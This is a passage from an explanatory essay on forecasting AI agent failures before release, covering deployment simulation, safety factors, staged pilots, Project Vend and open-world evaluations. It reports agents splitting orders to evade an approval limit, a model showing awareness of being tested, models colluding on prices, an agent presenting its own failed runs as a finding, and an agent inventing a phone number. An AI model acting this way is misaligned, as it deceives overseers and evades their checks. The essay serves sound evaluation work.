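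4. Fix the list of categories and the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The conversations are a random sample of real use, so situations that are rare in deployment are also rare in the test, and nobody has to guess how often they arise.

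The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out enterprise customers, outside developers, conversations with attached files and the Codex coding agent, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. The table shows six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

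| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The actual failure rate in deployment was at most twice the forecast in 15 of the 20 categories, and at most four times the forecast in 19. In the remaining category, calculator hacking, it was 21 times the forecast. Seven forecasts were too high, none by more than a factor of 1.5. The five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of 2 were all too low, so the method's largest errors made the model look safer than it was.

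The results for the other releases are similar. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series, and most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes in prohibited content much better than that of small ones. It was right for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by at least half, but for only 8 of the other 14. OpenAI's usual test prompts were right for 7 of the 13 and 9 of the 14. Three of the six large changes that the prompts missed involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. The simulation's one miss among the large changes was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third and the real rate rose by two thirds.

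### Findings against the method

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Most of its losses against the simple forecast came from fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Those losses were larger than all its gains in other categories, including the gain from correctly forecasting that lying about tools would triple.

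Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and a forecast of no change can never provide a warning. It makes sense to produce both forecasts and investigate the categories where they disagree.

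To trace their largest errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2 and their later ones with GPT-5.4 itself. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations removes any difference in what users ask, so a remaining gap between the simulated and real rates must come mainly from the test environment. That gap explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software than the one that handles real traffic. They have since fixed this.

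Chance may have contributed to the worst error, because a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is only three or four replies in a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations. But the 95% upper bound for so few replies is still below 5 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

A company that already uses an agent can check its simulation before the next release by running the current agent in it and comparing the results with how that agent has behaved in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as deception, and several of the misbehaviour errors were too large to be due to chance.

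If the simulation is wrong by about the same factor for the old agent and the new one, the tester can correct for it. In simulation, harassment fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 36.5 with GPT-5.4. Applying that drop to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its actual rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. Across the nine categories of prohibited content for which Williams and colleagues give the necessary figures, this correction would have improved four forecasts and worsened four. The typical error would have fallen only from about 1.5 to 1.4, so the tester would still need a safety factor.

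Simulations can't measure the rates of very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Why a record from chat may not fit an agent

A company with no conversations of its own can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of forecasts from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of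 the real rate. With private data, 95% of forecasts for GPT-5.4 fell within a factor of 4.

The public conversations gave the least accurate estimates for the kinds of misbehaviour closest to agents' work. For six categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. The size of that multiple is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole. Errors for these six were also significantly larger on a second measure, which is better suited to rare events. This is probably because WildChat contains little work with tools, and about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

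Even with better data, the method is limited because it regenerates only one response to a situation that an earlier model reached. This matters more for agents than for chat, where a single reply often contains the whole failure. An agent may go on to make hundreds of tool calls, and each can change a file, a stock level or another agent's next decision. The retailer's $9,999 orders, for example, came at the fifth step of a chain of reactions. Regenerating one response from last year's records would reveal them only if last year's agent had already brought the company to the fourth step.

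OpenAI has also applied the method to its employees' use of coding agents, with a language model imitating the tools. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is encouraging evidence that the method can predict the direction of change between models.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times with GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a difference too large to be chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. OpenAI treats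 these results as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of the agent's safety for customers.

Neither of these results compares a forecast rate for agents with the rate measured later, so they don't give a value for *n*. The factors of 2, 4 and 21 from chat are a reasonable first guess for an agent, but the factor for an agent could be higher than 21.

### From three failures to an estimate

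Suppose the retailer simulates 1,000 stock shortages, each from the first warning to the last delivery. A run fails if the stock agent splits an order to stay below the approval limit. Three runs fail, so the simulated failure rate is 0.3%.

Three failures in 1,000 runs are too few to estimate even the simulated failure rate precisely. If that rate were 0.78%, the tester would see three or fewer failures only about 5% of the time, so 0.78% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. More runs would reduce this uncertainty but would not make the test more realistic. The safety factor has to cover the lack of realism, so the tester applies it to the upper bound.

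The table shows what each figure would mean for a company that has 500 shortages a quarter.

| Failure rate | Calculation | Failures per quarter | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 ÷ 1,000 | 1.5 | Which of two agents to prefer, if both took the same test and the gap is large |
| 0.78% | 95% upper bound | 4 | Whether to pay for more simulated runs |
| 1.6% | Upper bound × 2 | 8 | How much staff time to set aside for finding and reversing split orders |
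| 16% | Upper bound × 21 | 80 | Whether the agent may place orders without a person's approval |

The company can use the 1.6% figure for decisions that are easy to revise. If it sets aside time to deal with eight split orders and finds twenty, it can assign more people. It should not rely on the figure for anything it can't undo, because in OpenAI's record a margin of a factor of 2 was too small for a quarter of the categories.

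The 16% figure shows what would happen if this simulation were as wrong as OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, and is not a prediction. If the retailer could accept 80 split orders in a quarter, it can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If it couldn't accept even one or two, the simulated rate of 0.3% is already too high, and it should change the agent or its permissions. The choice of *n* matters only if the number of split orders the retailer could accept lies between those extremes.

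In that middle range, a more realistic test is usually more useful than a larger one. If the retailer ran 4,000 simulations and 12 failed, the upper bound would drop to 0.49%, and multiplying it by 21 would give an estimate of 10%. If it kept the original 1,000 runs but showed that a factor of 4 was enough, the estimate would drop to about 3%.

Multiplying an upper bound by a pessimistic factor is deliberately cautious, and it counts some of the uncertainty twice, because the factor is based on past errors that were partly due to chance. With as few as three failures, this is an acceptable drawback of a simple method. A company with a long record of its own could instead combine the two sources of error statistically and get a narrower range.

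### What to publish

Other people can check a forecast only if the tester defined failure in advance. For the retailer, a failure might be "two or more orders for the same product within 48 hours, each below $10,000 and together above it". The definition should also state what the rate is a share of (here, shortages) and who or what decides whether a case counts as a failure. If a language model grades the cases, the tester should publish the model's version and exact instructions.

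Changing a simulation can make its earlier forecasts hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. The new forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000, even though OpenAI expected about as much prohibited content overall as with GPT-5.5. Most of this more than sixfold drop probably reflects the new measurement rather than better behaviour. A developer improving its measurement can run the old and new versions side by side for one release.

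The forecast should include the number of runs and failures, the safety factor and where it came from, and the resulting range. For the retailer, this would be 3 failures in 1,000 runs, a planning figure of 1.6%, and a pessimistic figure of 16% based on errors in chat. A company replacing an older agent should also include, for comparison, the forecast that the failure rate will stay the same.

The tester should date the forecast and list every later revision, because readers need that history to judge claims about the forecast's accuracy. Williams and colleagues published this history for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. They registered the first ones before the model's release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, they found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's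 rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value for their claim to have beaten that forecast from 0.20 to 0.66.

Finally, the tester should announce when they will compare the forecast with real use, then publish the results for every category, including those the forecast got wrong. Williams and colleagues chose the period from 7 to 21 days after release. The comparison has to measure the same thing as the forecast. If the retailer blocks split orders in response to the forecast, it should still count the agent's attempts to place them, because counting only the orders that get through would make the forecast look too pessimistic.

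Suppose the retailer finds attempts to split orders in 2% of real shortages, compared with 0.3% of simulated ones, a ratio of about 7. That ratio is a better starting point for its next forecast than any figure from chat, but with only one ratio measured so far, the next has an even chance of being larger.

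## Checking the prediction in stages of real use

A company can only find out how wrong its forecast was by putting its agents to real work. Reid and colleagues propose doing this gradually, so that mistakes are found while they are still small and reversible. Testing starts with a simulation, whose simplified scenarios give early clues about how the agents behave. It then moves to a realistic sandbox, which cuts the agents off from the outside world but gives them the constraints of the real job. The third stage is a pilot, a small deployment with extra safeguards and closer human supervision. The last stage is full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and some way to discover unknown ones, such as customer complaints.

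Reid and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which results are acceptable. The table suggests rules for the retailer's stock agent.

| Stage | Simplifications it removes | Who can be harmed | Result that should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Usually none, though adding a second agent is cheap | Nobody outside the test | So many failures that a realistic test would waste money |
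| Realistic sandbox | Isolation, the reduced action set, most of the artificial scenario, and as much of the short duration as the budget allows | Nobody, as long as the sandbox holds | A cautious forecast above what the company can accept, or any attempt to get out of the sandbox |
| Pilot | The rest of the artificial scenario | The customers, suppliers and staff involved | More attempted failures than forecast, or a kind of failure that the sandbox never produced |
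| Full deployment | Any limits on duration, permissions or the number of agents that remained in the pilot | Everyone who deals with the company | A rising failure rate or a new kind of failure, either of which sends the agent back to the pilot |

The decision to leave the sandbox matters most, because from then on a mistake can harm other people. The forecast used for that decision should therefore already include its safety factor.

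A pilot can also bring back simplifications that the sandbox had removed. If the retailer begins with one region, one agent and no permission to mark orders as critical, it is again testing an agent alone with fewer actions available, although now with real money. That may be the right way to start, but the result applies only to that arrangement.

Any mismatch between two stages is a reason to investigate before going on, even if the agent did better than expected. A pilot with unexpectedly few problems may mean that staff are quietly correcting the agent's orders, or that the agent never had a reason to split an order.

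Small pilots can reveal only large mismatches. If the retailer's pilot covers 50 stock shortages, it should expect about one attempt to split an order at the planning figure of 1.6% from the previous section. Four or more attempts would occur less than 1% of the time at that rate, so they would be a good reason to stop. Seeing no attempts would rule out the pessimistic figure of 16%, but this would happen 45% of the time if the true rate were 1.6% and 86% of the time if it were 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.6%, the retailer would need about 190 shortages without an attempt, which would take almost a year at 50 a quarter.

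### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a small shop is one of the few tasks that have both a well-known simulation and a real counterpart. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic and Andon Labs then started Project Vend, which gave an agent a real shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office, to see how the simulated research would carry over to the physical world.

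The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and averages each model's score over five runs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it measures whether an agent can stay coherent and profitable over a very long period. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August result in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

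The real shop opened in 2025, run by an agent nicknamed Claudius that used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it lost money. Claudius found suppliers and reordered stock competently, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Results improved with newer models, and by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the loss-making weeks had mostly stopped and Claudius had opened branches in New York and London.

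Claudius had trouble staying coherent in real use, as models had in the Vending-Bench simulation. It announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. On the night of 31 March 2025 it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

Customers caused much of the other trouble, but Epoch AI doesn't mention them in its description of the simulation, which lists stock, prices, suppliers, fees and disruptions. The customers were Anthropic employees, and they talked Claudius into giving discounts and free goods. One got it to announce that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Another nearly got it to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. A tester could add customers who haggle to the simulation, but probably wouldn't anticipate a request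 as unusual as the onion contract.

The customers' behaviour also changed. Anthropic says it helped that employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so some of the shop's improvement may not be due to the agent. When Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same test in their newsroom, the reporters found new ways to get things for free. A pilot that keeps the same few users for months can appear to improve simply because those users have lost interest in testing the agent's limits.

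Project Vend also shows how easily a company can track the wrong measure. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

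Nobody can use these results to calculate how far the simulation was off, because neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a simulated profit for the agent that ran the shop. The August simulation used later models and put them in competition. The real shop's only rival was a staff fridge that held the same drinks for free, so the shop couldn't have revealed price coordination. Anthropic also changed the model, tools, instructions and number of agents during the experiment, which makes it hard to say what turned the losses into profits.

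The real shop was partly artificial too. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. People stocked the shelves in both phases, and even in the second, Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

A fairer comparison would run the same version of the agent, with the same tools and instructions, in the simulation and the real shop at the same time. The tester could feed the real customers' messages into the simulation and compare discounts, refunds and losses each week. If the agent gave away twice as much in the real shop as in the simulation, two would be a first estimate of the safety factor for that failure.

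### Tied on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Before a pilot, a company can also give the agent work that its staff have already done. This tests the agent on realistic tasks without exposing customers to its mistakes. Epoch AI suggested picking tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how well AI does them.

Epoch has since done this with its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of those standards, and only 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work scoring 65% still fails the task, because a manager would have rejected it or sent it back.

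Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average in that round, at 65%. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

In November the pattern reversed. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied at the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A company that relied on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task.

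The 17-point gap is uncertain because an average over only 11 tasks can change a lot by chance. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about −3 to 37 points. Epoch's tasks also involve an unusual amount of research and judgement, so the same two models might rank differently at processing invoices.

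The graders' comments are at least as useful as the scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check for a finished report with a clear finding might have passed this work. In November, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model do all the grading.

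Many benchmarks of paid work miss such problems. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three and concluded that their tasks are so self-contained that a high score doesn't imply AI could do a whole job. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as its staff do. But these tasks end when the model hands in its work, so they can't show what happens when customers or colleagues respond to it.

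### Studying one long task closely

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for going further with open-world evaluations, which give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. Project Vend is one of the paper's examples.

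They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Developers can train on any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. But an agent can also fail a benchmark because of something trivial, such as a CAPTCHA, when it could have done everything else.

In their own first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a review. It submitted a breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

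People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details that the researchers had given it. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

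The record also showed a failure that wasn't visible in the outcome: the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app although its sound switch did nothing, so even acceptance by a real institution is a weak measure of quality.

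Such evaluations are very weak statistical evidence. A single success is compatible with almost any success rate, since even an agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts will sometimes succeed on the first try. For the same reason, the invented phone number shows that this agent can make up data but not how often it does. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, since websites and reviewers change. The records can be hundreds of millions of tokens long, so even careful readers may miss something.

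These weaknesses matter less if the tester wants to know what could go wrong. The retailer might run one open-world evaluation before its pilot, such as having the agent manage a single product line for a month while someone reviews everything it does. If the agent invents a delivery date, the tester can go back to the sandbox, set up a hundred situations where it could do the same, and measure how often it does.

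### Harm done by the test itself

The more realistic a test becomes, the more people it can affect. Kapoor and colleagues stopped both trial runs before submitting an app, to avoid adding to Apple's queue. They also warned Apple about their results four weeks before publishing, because anyone who built the same set-up could submit apps in large numbers.

In 2026, agents under test affected systems outside their test environments. Testers should therefore check from inside a sandbox, before an agent enters it, that the agent won't be able to reach live accounts or outside networks. They should also be able to halt the agent quickly.

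In a pilot, the agent has to reach the outside world, so the company limits the damage in other ways. It can cap spending and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. It should also tell customers and suppliers that they are dealing with an AI agent and give them a person to complain to. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that reviews the first one's actions as they happen. Their researchers found the invented phone number only when they read the records, after the agent had given it to Apple.

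### Failures that supervision hides

These precautions make a pilot safer but also less like full deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that closer supervision can hide coordination problems that appear only when people become less involved.

Suppose the stock agent tries to split orders in 2% of shortages, and a supervisor who reads every order stops nine out of ten attempts. Only 0.2% of shortages then lead to a split order, which seems to confirm the simulated rate of 0.3%. If the company then ends this review, the rate of split orders rises to 2%, although the agent hasn't changed. Counting all attempts from the start, including those the supervisor stops, avoids this mistake.

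Supervision can also change what the agent attempts, and counting can't correct for that. If a supervisor answers questions within minutes, the agent doesn't have to decide alone, and if the supervisor corrects a wrong supplier address on the first day, that prevents weeks of misdirected orders. When the supervisor leaves, the agent faces situations that never arose in the pilot.

The company should therefore withdraw supervision in steps and treat each step as a new test. It might have the supervisor check a random half of the orders before they go out and the other half the next morning, while the company can still cancel them. It should leave out any orders it can't cancel, and the agent should not know which half an order is in. If the agent attempts more splits in the half with the later check, the close supervision was holding the rate down.

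### Rare failures and new models

A pilot will probably miss rare failures. If a failure happens in 1 of every 10,000 shortages, a pilot covering 50 shortages has a 0.5% chance of including it. Even in full deployment, with 500 shortages a quarter, the retailer would wait five years on average to see one.

For such failures, Reid and colleagues prefer deliberately difficult tests to more repetitions under normal conditions. In the sandbox, for example, the tester can give two agents contradictory goals. During a pilot, the company can invite employees to try to mislead the agent, as Anthropic's employees did. These tests show which failures are possible but not how often they will happen with ordinary customers.

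Staged testing is also slow compared with how often new models are released. Less than four weeks passed between Epoch's two sets of results, and in that time successors to both leading models came out. The retailer's pilot of 190 shortages would take almost a year, and its results would not automatically apply to a new model. The retailer can keep using the old version during the pilot if the developer still offers it, but will eventually have to switch.

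The tester should return to the sandbox for a new model but doesn't have to repeat everything. The tester can turn the pilot's records of real shortages into realistic scenarios and run them with both the old and the new model. If a language model grades the results, Reid and colleagues also advise checking it against human graders again, because a grader that was accurate for one model may not be accurate for the next.

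If the new model fails no more often than the old one and in no new ways, a shorter pilot may be enough. The pilot should still include the real suppliers and customers, since sandbox results could be misleading for the new model in a way they weren't for the old one. The company can leave its largest orders with the old model until the pilot ends.
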